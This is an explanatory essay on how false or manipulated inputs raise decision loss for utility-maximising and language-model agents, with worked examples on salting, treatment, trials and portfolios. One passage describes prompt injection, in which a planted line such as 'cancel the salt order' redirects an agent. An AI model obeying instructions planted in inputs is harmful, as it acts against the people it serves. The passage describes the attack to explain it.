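# How False or Manipulated Inputs Affect the Decisions of Utility-Maximising and Language-Model Agents

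## How the cost of a bad input is measured

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. The agent forms beliefs about the world from inputs such as measurements, documents, messages, search results and its own stored notes, then chooses an action based on those beliefs. The outcome depends on both the action and circumstances outside the agent's control. A false input may leave the agent worse off, or it may not change the agent's action at all. Decision theory has a standard way to measure how much worse off the agent is, most of which was developed before language models existed.

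An input can be bad in two ways. An *erroneous input* is false by accident, as when a thermometer drifts or a clerk swaps two digits. A *manipulated input* is one that somebody has falsified, selected or worded to change the agent's choice. It may contain no false statements, as when a seller shows a buyer only the good reviews.

### From a forecast to a slippery car park

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a manager who must decide in the evening whether to salt a car park. The manager loses 10 points for salting if the night stays above freezing, 100 points for not salting if it freezes, and nothing otherwise. The manager sees a temperature forecast, and the chance of freezing is 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9 per cent, depending on how uncertain the forecast is. These four values are equally likely.

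Suppose the true chance of frost tonight is 15.9 per cent, but a fault on the forecast website displays it as 0.6 per cent. Three things could keep this error from causing an accident. The manager may distrust the page, having scraped ice off a windscreen that morning. The manager may believe the page but salt anyway, because the firm salts every night in January. Or the manager may believe it and leave the ground bare, but no frost comes, as happens on about 84 in 100 nights like this one. The error can cause someone to slip only if none of these happens. A milder fault that displayed 10.6 per cent would have left the manager with a false belief but still with good reason to salt.

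### Expected utility, margin and decision loss

The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its outcomes, with their probabilities as weights. If p(s) is the probability of a state of the world s, and u(a, s) is the value of taking action a in that state, then

U_p(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s), summed over all states s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but also sets out four challenges to the theory, including risk aversion and probabilities too vague to write as one number. The car park example raises none of these difficulties. At a true frost chance of 15.9 per cent, leaving the ground bare has an expected utility of −15.9. Salting has an expected utility of −8.4, because it wastes 10 points on the 84 per cent of nights that stay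 mild. Salting is therefore better by 7.5 points, and this gap between the best action and the next best is called the *margin*.

A manager who leaves the ground bare loses those 7.5 points. This amount is the *decision loss*, or regret, defined as the true expected utility of the best available action minus that of the action taken. The *decision threshold* in this problem is a frost chance of one in eleven, about 9 per cent, at which the two actions have equal expected utility.

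The loss is an expected value, so it stays at 7.5 whether or not frost comes. This holds even on the 84 nights when the false forecast saved the firm some salt, because the manager could not have known which nights those would be, and a policy of trusting that forecast loses money over a winter. People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions, with the odds stated, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey grant that results can still be useful evidence. When an observer cannot see what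 the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some sign of a bad decision, and a run of similar results can correct an estimate of the odds.

The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the point with poker and describes the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning. But the option most likely to succeed does not always have the highest expected utility. Leaving the car park unsalted works out well on 84 nights in 100, yet it is the worse decision because each of the other 16 nights costs ten times as much as a wasted load of salt.

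Measuring the loss also requires choosing whose probabilities to use. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) would score someone who takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry against the forecast the person saw. This is the right standard for deciding whether the person reasoned well. By that standard, a manager who acts sensibly on a false forecast, with no reason to doubt it, has made no mistake, even though the forecast led to a loss of 7.5 points. Decision loss uses the true probabilities, meaning those that accurate evidence would support, so it measures the damage whether or not the manager was at fault.

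### What an input is worth

An input can only help by changing what the agent does. The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from seeing an input before choosing. Dittmer and Jensen (1997), in *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*, write it as one expected utility minus another. The first is the expected utility of the best action after each possible observation, averaged according to how likely each observation is. The second is the expected utility of the best action without looking.

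With no forecast, the manager never salts, because the average frost chance of 8.0 per cent is below the threshold. The expected score is −8.0 a night. With an accurate forecast, the manager salts on the two riskier kinds of night and averages −5.7, so the forecast is worth 2.3 points a night.

In *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, Shachter (1999) notes that the chance to observe something extra cannot lower the best attainable expected utility, because an agent can always ignore it. The result assumes that the agent knows how the observation relates to the truth, and false inputs break that assumption. If somebody swaps 0.6 with 15.9 and 4.8 with 10.6 on the display, a manager who trusts it averages −11.5 and would do better with no forecast. A manager who knows about the swap reverses it and gets the full 2.3 points. The two managers differ in their *source model*, the assumptions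 an agent makes about how often, and in which direction, a source is wrong.

### Two kinds of agent

Some programs hold explicit probabilities, multiply them by utilities and take the action with the highest total. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models such an agent with two sets of probabilities, the true ones in the environment and the agent's own, which may be wrong but which it must use to choose. Anyone who knows the agent's utilities and how it updates its beliefs can work out how a false input will affect it.

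A large language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an *LLM agent* when the software around it turns some of that text into actions towards a goal, such as searching, buying or running code. Unlike a utility-maximising agent, it can act without a table of probabilities or utilities. An experimenter can ask it for a probability, but the answer is just more text, and Yamin and colleagues warn that the stated probability may have no connection to the model's decisions.

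Language models also receive inputs other than the user's question. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds documents related to the question and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model uses these passages to answer. In *tool use*, the model writes a request, such as a web search or database query, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text. Both methods give the model facts that its training lacked, but they can also let strangers write part of its input.

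A language-model agent receives both evidence and instructions as text, so an attacker can use *prompt injection*, which means planting text in an input that the agent then treats as an instruction. This attack is hardly possible against a program with a fixed table. For example, a web page with the line "cancel the salt order" can change the agent's action without changing its beliefs about the weather.

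### Splitting the loss in two

A bad choice after a false input may come from the belief or from the step between belief and action. Let p stand for the true probabilities and q for the agent's beliefs. Let a_p and a_q be the best actions under each, and a the action that the agent takes. Then

decision loss = U_p(a_p) − U_p(a) = [U_p(a_p) − U_p(a_q)] + [U_p(a_q) − U_p(a)].

The first bracket is the loss from wrong beliefs, the expected utility an agent would lose by acting faithfully on q when p is true. It cannot be negative, because no action has higher expected utility than a_p under p. The second bracket is the loss from not acting faithfully on those beliefs, and it can be positive or negative.

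In the car park example, the true chance is 15.9 per cent and the manager believes it is 0.6 per cent, so the belief favours leaving the ground bare and the first bracket is 7.5. If the manager does leave it bare, the second bracket is zero and the total is 7.5. If the manager salts out of habit, the second bracket is −7.5 and the total is zero, because ignoring the false belief has undone the harm. With only two actions, ignoring a belief that favours the wrong one always has this effect, because the only alternative is the right one. With three or more actions, the agent may reject a bad action and choose a worse one.

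Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply this split to language models. They show a model a table of past cases and ask, in separate conversations, for the probability of an outcome and for a decision under stated costs. Their inputs are accurate, so the experiment tests only the measuring method and the models' reasoning. The second part is sometimes negative. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first stated its probability and then chose with that figure in view, its actions on the tabular task were on average better than those its stated beliefs implied.

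Such a result could mean that the model compensated for a bad belief or that it acted on a different belief from the one it reported. Sun and colleagues do not assume that a reported probability is the model's real one, so some of what they count as belief loss could come from errors in reporting.

A related quantity, the *belief-action gap*, has a confusingly similar definition. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the value an agent gives up, by its own beliefs, when it does not take the action those beliefs favour: U_q(a_q) − U_q(a). The gap is never negative because it uses q to value the action, whereas the second bracket uses p. The manager who believes the probability is 0.6 per cent and salts anyway has a belief-action gap of 9.3 points, but salting saves 7.5 points under the true probability. A large gap therefore shows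 that an agent acted inconsistently with its beliefs, but whether this did harm depends on whether those beliefs were true.

Hullman and colleagues divide the loss from wrong beliefs into three parts: wrong starting assumptions, misreading of the signal and faulty updating. Their division was meant for human subjects who receive accurate signals. A false input adds a source of loss outside the agent. The agent can read the input correctly, update its belief by the rules, choose the best action given that belief, and still suffer the full loss.

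### Accuracy, changed choices and decision loss

Experimenters who feed false information to an agent can measure its accuracy, its rate of changed choices and its decision loss. *Accuracy* is how close the agent's beliefs or answers are to the truth. The *rate of changed choices* is how often the agent acts differently from how it would have acted on the true input. One of these measures can change without the others changing, as four versions of the car park example show.

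| True chance of frost | Chance the manager believes | Error in belief | Action | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 60% | 44.1 points | salts (unchanged) | 0 |
| 10.6% | 4.8% | 5.8 points | leaves bare (changed) | 1.6 |
| 15.9% | 0.6% | 15.3 points | leaves bare (changed) | 7.5 |
| 0.6% | 15.9% | 15.3 points | salts (changed) | 9.3 |

The least accurate belief causes no loss. Each of the other three changes one choice, but the largest of their losses is almost six times the smallest. When several actions have nearly the same expected utility, which is called a *flat maximum*, choices can change often with very little loss. Counting changed choices is also less reliable for language models, because they often pick their words partly at random and may choose differently when given the same true input twice. Without a control run, an experimenter will attribute some of that variation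 to the false input.

Decision loss is awkward to use because it is measured in the units of a particular problem. Sun and colleagues divide it by the largest loss the problem allows, but still advise against comparing averages across tasks with different costs or probabilities.

Training experiments show that belief accuracy and decision loss can improve by very different amounts. When Sun and colleagues rewarded a model only for accurate probabilities, its beliefs improved much more than its decisions in separate conversations. When they rewarded only good decisions, decision loss fell, but the part due to the model's stated beliefs barely changed.

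In weather forecasting, Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches the observed weather, from its value to people who use it to make decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, report measurements of this value from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for rain above 5 mm in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. A single high-resolution forecast had value for users whose precautions cost a moderate share of the loss they might prevent. For users whose precautions cost a very high or very low share, the same forecast was no more useful than knowing how often such rain usually falls.

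Many experiments nevertheless measure accuracy rather than losses. Yamin and colleagues describe recent work on the probabilities that language models state as largely concerned with accuracy and calibration, which is whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues similarly complain that most studies of how people read charts of uncertain data measure perceptual accuracy or ask people how satisfied or confident they feel. To calculate a loss, researchers need to know the payoffs and probabilities as well as the choices made. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI help, and found that only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision.

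## When a single decision survives a false input

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease the patient may or may not have. Treatment gains 90 points if the patient is ill and costs 10 if the patient is well. Leaving the patient alone scores 0 in both cases. If p is the probability of illness, treating has an expected utility of

90p − 10(1 − p) = 100p − 10.

This is above zero when p is above 0.10, so the decision threshold is 0.10. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (v. Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) gives a general formula for the threshold in problems with two actions and two states. In the doctor's case, it reduces to the loss from treating a well patient divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from treating an ill one, or 10/(10 + 90).

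Suppose the true probability is 0.30, which makes treating 20 points better than not treating. If a laboratory mix-up raises the reported figure to 0.95, the doctor still treats the patient and the loss is zero. If the mix-up lowers the figure to 0.05, the doctor does not treat and the loss is 20, although 0.05 is much closer to the truth than 0.95. With a true probability of 0.11, treating is better by only 1 point, so a report of 0.09 changes the doctor's choice but the loss is only 1.

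When belief and truth lie on the same side of the threshold, the doctor takes the right action and loses nothing. When they lie on opposite sides, the doctor takes the worse of two actions, and the loss is the gap between them:

loss = |100p − 10| = 100 × |p − 0.10|.

Here p is the true probability. The doctor's belief determines whether there is a loss but not how large it is, so if the true probability is 0.30, reports of 0.09 and 0 cause the same loss. The loss from a false alarm is at most 10 points, when the patient is certainly well, but the loss from false reassurance can reach 90.

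### A limit on the loss for any number of actions

Doctors usually have more than two options, such as ordering a second test or waiting a week. A simple proof gives a limit on the loss that holds for any number of options. Let U(a) be the true expected utility of action a, and V(a) the agent's estimate of it. Suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than ε. Let a* be the action with the highest true expected utility, and b the action the agent takes because its estimate is highest.

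1. U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the estimate for b is at most ε too high.
2. V(b) ≥ V(a*), because the agent preferred b.
3. V(a*) ≥ U(a*) − ε, because the estimate for a* is at most ε too low.

Together these steps give U(b) ≥ U(a*) − 2ε, so the decision loss is at most 2ε. If the margin is greater than 2ε, every action other than a* would lose more than 2ε, so the agent must take a* and the loss is zero.

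The loss reaches 2ε only when the agent underrates the best action by ε and overrates another by ε. An error that shifts every estimate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. If a hospital's records overstate the outcomes of treated and untreated patients alike by 50 points, the doctor's choices don't change. In the treatment problem, only the estimate for treating can be wrong, because not treating scores 0 whatever the probability of illness. The doctor therefore loses at most ε. If the true probability is 0.30, a false report changes the choice only if it is below 0.10, which lowers the estimate for treating by more than 20 points.

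False inputs usually affect ε by giving an agent wrong probabilities. If an input moves probability δ from some states to others, and an action's best and worst outcomes differ by R points, the agent misjudges that action by at most δ × R. For treatment, R is 100, so moving 0.05 of probability from "ill" to "well" lowers the estimate by 5 points. The guarantee is therefore useful only when R is moderate. It does not depend on the number of actions, although having more actions makes the agent more likely to overrate at least one by nearly the full ε.

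### Why small errors cost little on average

The 2ε bound covers the worst case. The average cost of a small error is usually far lower. Suppose a test overstates every patient's probability of illness by the same amount ε, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The doctor makes a wrong decision only for patients whose true probability lies between 0.10 − ε and 0.10. These patients make up a share ε of the total. Their losses run from 0 at the threshold to 100ε at the far edge of the band, so the average among them is 50ε. Averaged over all patients, the loss is

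ε × 50ε = 50ε².

With ε at 0.02, the doctor wrongly treats 2 patients in 100 and loses an average of 1 point on each, or 0.02 points per patient overall. Doubling the error to 0.04 doubles both the number of wrong decisions and the average loss from each, so the overall loss rises fourfold, to 0.08 points per patient. For comparison, a doctor with accurate probabilities averages 40.5 points per patient. A test that understates the probabilities by the same amount causes the same loss, because it affects an equally wide band on the other side of the threshold.

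A doctor can also have accurate probabilities but use the wrong threshold. For this case, v. Winterfeldt and Edwards show that expected value falls with the square of the distance between the threshold used and the correct one. With the doctor's payoffs, the loss is again 50 times the squared distance.

The even spread of patients simplifies the arithmetic, but the result holds for any smooth spread. If twice as many patients lie near the threshold, the loss doubles but still grows with ε². The result fails when patients bunch together. If every patient has a true probability of 0.11, understating it by 0.02 changes every decision and loses 1 point per patient, 50 times the loss in the evenly spread population. The calculation also assumes that the error is unrelated to what is at stake for each patient, but a person falsifying the reports could target the patients for whom a wrong decision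 loses the most points.

### Choices along a scale

Doses, prices and budgets can take any value in a range, and nearly every error in belief changes such a choice a little. Suppose the doctor must now set a dose between 0 and 1. An ill patient should ideally get a full dose and a well one none, and the harm is 100 times the square of the distance from that ideal. The best dose then equals the probability of illness. If the true probability is p, giving a dose x leads to an expected loss of 100(x − p)² compared with the best dose.

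If the truth is 0.30 and the doctor believes 0.35, the dose is slightly too high and the loss is a quarter of a point. A belief of 0.40 leads to a loss of 1 point. The report of 0.95, which caused no loss when the doctor could only treat or not treat, now causes a loss of 42 points, while the report of 0.05 causes a loss of 6 instead of 20. When the doctor chooses along a smooth scale, every error changes the decision, but small errors cause very little loss. Most errors leave a yes-or-no decision unchanged, though even a small one can sometimes cause a large loss.

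A decision can survive a small error in its inputs because a smooth curve is level at its highest point. Near the top, the height falls roughly with the square of the distance moved, so a short move lowers it very little. This property is called the flat maximum. By v. Winterfeldt and Edwards's account, people working in decision analysis had rediscovered it "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times" before 1973. They were dismayed because experimenters were paying subjects to respond as well as possible, and flat maxima meant that careless subjects lost almost nothing.

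One payment scheme in v. Winterfeldt and Edwards, the quadratic scoring rule, has the same form as the dose problem. A person states a probability r that something is true and receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it is true and 1 − r² if it is false. Stating their real belief gives the highest expected payment, and any other answer lowers it by the square of the answer's distance from that belief. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.5 but says 0.6 expects to receive 0.74 instead of 0.75.

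They also analysed tasks with two possible answers. In one, the subject judges which of two lights is brighter and earns a cent for each correct answer. The best policy is to choose whichever light seems more likely to be brighter, which means using a threshold of one half. If the subject's probabilities are spread evenly, any threshold between a quarter and three quarters loses at most about 8 per cent of the best possible earnings. Picking a new threshold at random on every trial loses no more than 12 per cent.

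In another task, the subject listens for a tone that may be hidden in noise. What the subject hears varies from trial to trial around one average when the tone is present and another when it is absent, and the subject says "yes" when it exceeds some level. According to a calculation by v. Winterfeldt and Edwards, setting that level a full standard deviation too high or too low causes a loss of about 10 per cent or less. But the loss is slightly larger, at 12 per cent, if the two averages are two standard deviations apart and the tone is present half the time.

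The losses are proportionally larger when measured against the value of the information. A subject who ignores the lights and guesses still earns half a cent per trial, against three quarters of a cent for one who judges as well as possible, so looking at the lights is worth a quarter of a cent. A threshold of one quarter loses a sixteenth of a cent, which is 8 per cent of total earnings but 25 per cent of what looking was worth. v. Winterfeldt and Edwards suggest this second scale as an index of how careless a subject is. The difference between the two scales is wider in the doctor's case. Treating every patient without a test averages 40 points, only half a point less than treating with perfect probabilities. A constant error of 0.05 loses 0.125 points per patient, which is 0.3 per cent of the total but a quarter of the test's value.

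When a maximum is flat, a large drop in accuracy can also cause only a small loss. In the tone task, v. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that if a subject's threshold for saying "yes" drifts randomly enough to reduce the measured sensitivity of their hearing by 30 per cent, their earnings fall by less than 10 per cent.

### Equal weights

An agent that combines several measurements can also be wrong about how much each one matters. A linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians usually use regression to find the weights that best fit past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects evidence that models with cruder weights often predict about as well as regression models, and sometimes better.

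In one of Dawes's examples, faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students some years after admission. Dawes predicted the ratings from a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's former college. When he fitted regression weights on half of the students and tested them on the other half, the predictions correlated 0.38 with the faculty ratings. Giving all three measurements equal weight raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty ratings, but Dawes could use only 23 students for that comparison because the committee had changed its rating scale.

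Flatness explains why equal weights do little harm, but not why they did better than regression weights. Regression estimates its weights from a limited number of cases, and chance patterns in those cases distort them. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 to 20 cases per measurement before its weights outperform equal ones on new data. Half of the Oregon sample provides about 18 cases per measurement, so regression had no clear advantage.

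An agent that misjudges how much a measurement matters usually makes only a minor error, but misjudging whether it is good or bad is serious. Suppose the ideal score gives one measurement twice the weight of another, and the two are uncorrelated and on the same scale. A score with equal weights has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal one, or 0.98 if the two measurements have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. But if the agent uses equal weights and subtracts the less important measurement when it should add it, the correlation in the uncorrelated case drops to 0.32.

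Dawes sets conditions that fit this result. Someone has to choose relevant measurements and know whether a higher value of each should raise or lower the prediction. He thought experts were good at this but poor at combining the measurements. In a study by Einhorn that he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

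Dawes's simplest model subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Among 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they had sex, compared with 2 of the 30 happy ones. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the example and warns couples to rate their happiness before they start counting. In one follow-up study, participants counted first, and one woman decided to divorce after seeing her totals. Dawes suspected that counting first had inflated the correlation in that study, which was 0.81, compared with 0.40 in the Oregon study. These figures measure accuracy rather than decision loss.

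### Where small errors are expensive

v. Winterfeldt and Edwards drew a broad conclusion from flat maxima. They argued that the world functions as well as it does because even major stupidity and selfishness among decision-makers usually produce only minor losses in expected value. The mathematics does not support so general a claim. It shows that losses are small when payoffs change smoothly, when the stakes are moderate and when an error is small compared with the spread of cases. Each of these conditions can fail.

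Small errors matter more when the stakes are very unequal. Suppose treating a well patient still loses 10 points, but treating an ill one now gains 9,990 because the disease is deadly without treatment. The threshold falls to 0.001, and the expected loss from a wrong decision is 10,000 times the distance between the true probability and 0.001. If the true probability is 0.004 and the report rounds it to zero, the doctor does not treat, for an expected loss of 30 points. Under the original payoffs, the same rounding would not have changed the decision. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards similarly note that multiplying all monetary payoffs by the same factor leaves the percentage loss unchanged, but a small percentage of a huge stake is still a large sum.

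A short trial is a poor test of a false input whose damage comes from rare events. With the new payoffs, if every patient has a 0.2 per cent chance of illness, treating is better by 10 points per patient on average. Suppose a false report that the chance is 0.05 per cent persuades the doctor not to treat, and a hospital reviews the results after 100 patients. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of them was ill, in which case the hospital would find a saving of 1,000 points and the false report would look like an improvement. Over 100,000 patients, about 200 would be ill, and the policy would do about a million points worse than treating everyone.

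A cliff is a point at which a slightly different action has a much worse outcome. In the dosing problem, believing 0.35 when the truth was 0.30 lost a quarter of a point. Now suppose that any dose above 0.33 poisons the patient and loses another 500 points, but the doctor doesn't know this because of a misplaced decimal in the records. The same mistaken belief leads to the same dose of 0.35, but the loss is now just over 500 points. The 2ε bound still holds, but it no longer guarantees a small loss, because the doctor has misjudged the value of this dose by about 500 points and ε is no longer small.

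Hard constraints, such as a limited stock or a legal limit, can do similar damage to a whole plan. Suppose a course of treatment takes ten tablets, one a day, and is useless if incomplete. A clinic with 1,000 tablets can treat 100 patients. If its stock record is 5 per cent too high, at 1,050, the clinic starts 105 patients on the same morning. After nine days it has used 945 tablets and has 55 left. Only 55 patients finish, so a 5 per cent error loses 45 per cent of the possible benefit. Planners who try to get the most out of a resource tend to have this problem, because the best plan on paper often uses all the recorded stock. Starting only 95 patients would have meant 5 fewer courses than the true stock allowed, but all 95 patients could have finished even if the clinic had held up to 50 fewer tablets.

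### Finding the range over which a choice holds

Whether a decision is fragile depends on its numbers. Analysts often check for fragility with an *influence diagram*, a graph whose nodes stand for the uncertainties, choices and values in a decision problem. Arrows show which quantities depend on which others, and what the decision-maker will know before each choice. In *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst changes the numbers in the diagram and records when the best choice changes.

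The simplest version varies one number and holds the others fixed. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, call the range over which the current strategy stays best its *admissible interval*. When the number is a probability, each strategy's expected utility plots as a straight line against it, and the interval ends where another strategy's line crosses above the current one. The distance to the crossing is the current gap in expected utility between the two strategies divided by the difference in their slopes. For the doctor at 0.30, the gap is 20 and the slopes differ by 100, so the probability can fall by 0.20 before the choice changes. It can rise to 1 without changing the choice.

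In their example, a woman can buy a weather report before deciding whether to take an umbrella. If the chance of sun is 60 per cent, her best strategy is to buy the report and follow it. This remains true for any chance between 44 and 84 per cent. Outside that range, she does better to decide without the report. The strategy also remains best with a fairly poor report, as long as it correctly predicts at least 57 per cent of rainy days.

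In a common textbook example, a landowner can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill for oil. In the version in *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012), the best strategy is to test and then drill only if the result is positive. The owner values this strategy as much as $5.21 million in cash. Drilling without a test is worth $3.17 million, so a false rumour that persuades the owner to skip the test costs about $2 million. Paying for the test and drilling regardless of the result is worth −$16.83 million. An owner who trusts a faulty laboratory that reports every field as positive does this, and loses about $22 million compared with the best strategy, more than ten times the cost of the rumour.

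The best strategy also depends on how much the owner dislikes risk. An owner indifferent to risk should drill without testing, while one five times as risk-averse as the owner in the original example should neither test nor drill. A mistake about the owner's preferences can therefore change the choice even when every probability is accurate.

Breese and Fertig (2013), in *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams*, studied decisions in which several probabilities are uncertain at once. Their oil problem has different numbers, and the best choice is to drill without a test, with an expected value of 40.0. They let the probabilities for the amount of oil, the rock structure and the cost of drilling vary within ranges, and solved the problem for all 1,296 combinations of the end points. With ranges 0.05 wide, the expected value could be anywhere from 34.5 to 51.5, but skipping the test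 was the best choice in every combination. With ranges 0.10 wide, a cheap test was sometimes better, although an owner who skipped it should still drill. A landowner could be quite wrong about what the field is worth and still make the right choice, because the same errors raise or lower the value of several options together.

Solving every combination soon becomes impractical as problems grow. Breese and Fertig's method solves the diagram only once, keeping a lowest and a highest possible value for each action. It discards an action only if its highest value is below another action's lowest. This is safe but very cautious. Even at a width of 0.01, where the full calculation ruled out everything except skipping the test, their method kept both the cheap test and a perfect one as candidates. The 2ε bound is cautious for a similar reason. It allows for errors that lower the best action's value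 and raise another's, even when a real error would move both in the same direction.

Varying one number at a time has the opposite weakness: it can miss errors that matter only in combination. Suppose the doctor's patient has a true probability of 0.12. The doctor would still treat if the only error were a report of 0.105. The doctor would also treat if the only error were believing that treating a well patient loses 11 points instead of 10, which raises the threshold to about 0.109. With both errors, the reported probability falls below the threshold, so the doctor fails to treat and loses 2 points.

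An admissible interval also doesn't show how much is lost when an input falls outside it. If a patient's true probability of illness is 0.11, a small error can change the doctor's decision, but the wrong choice loses only 1 point. Sainfort and Jalal (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Decision Models*, reviewed ten kinds of sensitivity analysis and concluded that all of them handle decisions between nearly equal options badly. They proposed two replacements. One extends the idea of flat maxima by measuring relative expected loss. The other calculates the probability that the best strategy beats the next best by at least a given amount, and then varies the amount. Suppose the doctor knows only that the probability of illness is between 0.05 and 0.35, with every value equally likely. There is an 83 per cent chance that treating is the better choice, and a 50 per cent chance that it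 is better by at least 10 points. In the remaining 17 per cent of cases treating is a mistake, but it never loses more than 5 points.

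## Choosing among many options on noisy estimates

Suppose a hospital runs a trial of each of ten treatments, not knowing that they all work equally well. Each trial's estimate of the benefit contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The hospital adopts the treatment with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 1.54 points too high, even though none of the trials was biased. A treatment is more likely to be chosen if the error in its estimate happens to be high, so the chosen treatment's error is usually positive.

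*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. An agent that takes its estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect that option to turn out worse than estimated. If the hospital had picked a treatment at random, the estimate for that treatment would have been right on average.

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. It averages 0.85 with three equal options, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) gives a general limit of σ√(2 log m) for m options whose errors have standard deviation σ, where log is the natural logarithm. When σ is 1, the limit is 2.15 for ten options and 5.3 for a million. In one of the paper's examples, a scientist measures 2,000 genes and reports the one most strongly correlated with weight change. Russo and Zou expect less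 exaggeration if one gene really is far more strongly correlated than the rest, because chance then has less influence on which gene comes top.

### Disappointment and loss

The hospital with ten equal treatments will be disappointed, but its decision loss is zero, because no other choice would have been better. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the distinction exact for companies that test several versions of a product and keep the best performer. They subtract two things from the winner's estimate: its own true value, which gives the disappointment, and the true value of the best option. The difference between the two results is the decision loss:

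If the chosen option and the best option have the same estimated value, the difference between their true values equals the difference between their estimation errors. With error defined as estimate minus true value, the chosen option's error minus the best option's error equals the best option's true value minus the chosen option's true value.

The estimate cancels out when the loss is calculated, so an estimate can be much too high without causing any loss, and an accurate estimate of a poor option does not make it a good choice.

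With two options, the loss is easy to calculate. Let one treatment be truly better by d, and let each estimate have an independent error with standard deviation 1. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The hospital picks the worse treatment when that difference exceeds d in the wrong direction, which has probability Φ(−d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each wrong choice loses d, so

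expected loss = d × Φ(−d/√2).

| True gap d | Chance of picking the worse option | Expected loss | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The hospital often chooses wrongly when the gap is small, but it loses little each time. A wrong choice loses a lot when the gap is large, but the errors in the estimates are rarely big enough to cause one. The average loss peaks at only 0.24 points, at a gap of about 1.06, where mistakes are still fairly common and each one loses about a point. Disappointment, by contrast, falls steadily as the gap widens.

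Adding options can raise the loss considerably. If one treatment is 1 point better than nine equal rivals, the hospital picks it only 34 per cent of the time and loses 0.66 points on average, because any of the nine may score higher in its trial by chance.

Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with equal gaps between them. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the published figures for disappointment after a consultant noticed an error. With gaps of 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper, and the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. With gaps of zero, all three options are equally good, but Smith and Winkler count only a third of choices as correct.

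### When someone raises an estimate on purpose

Random errors are as likely to favour the best treatment as its rivals, but a manipulator can choose which estimate to change and in which direction. Suppose the hospital's estimates are exact, except that one manufacturer can add k points to the estimate for its own treatment. If that treatment is slightly less than k points worse than the best one, the hospital will choose it and lose nearly k points. With k = 1, the loss is about half the 2ε limit and about four times the worst average loss from choosing between two options whose estimates have random errors of standard deviation 1.

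If the treatment is worse by more than k, the manipulation fails and the hospital loses nothing. But this limit protects the hospital less when there are many options, because a manipulator who can promote any one of them will probably find one that is worse by just under k. Sellers have this kind of influence over their own goods when they write the product listings that shopping agents read.

Larger trials reduce random errors but not a fixed manipulation. If the hospital makes every trial four times as large, the typical random error halves and the worst average loss from choosing between two treatments falls from 0.24 to 0.12, but the manufacturer can still add k.

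### Portfolio choice

Investors choose among many options at once, since they must decide how much of each asset to hold. In the standard model, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor with holdings x maximises

xᵀμ − (γ/2) xᵀΣx.

Here μ lists each asset's expected return above the risk-free rate, Σ contains the variances of the returns and the covariances between them, and γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Investors estimate μ and Σ from past returns, so those inputs contain errors.

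Chopra and Ziemba (1993), in *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice*, simulated how estimation errors affect an investor who cannot sell assets short (hold negative amounts of them). They measured the loss as an equivalent sum of cash and found that errors in expected returns could cause a substantial loss, while errors in variances and covariances mattered much less. Expected returns are also harder to estimate. If an asset's annual return has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, ten years of data give its average return with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, which may be almost as large as the average itself. Ten years of monthly returns give the standard deviation with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

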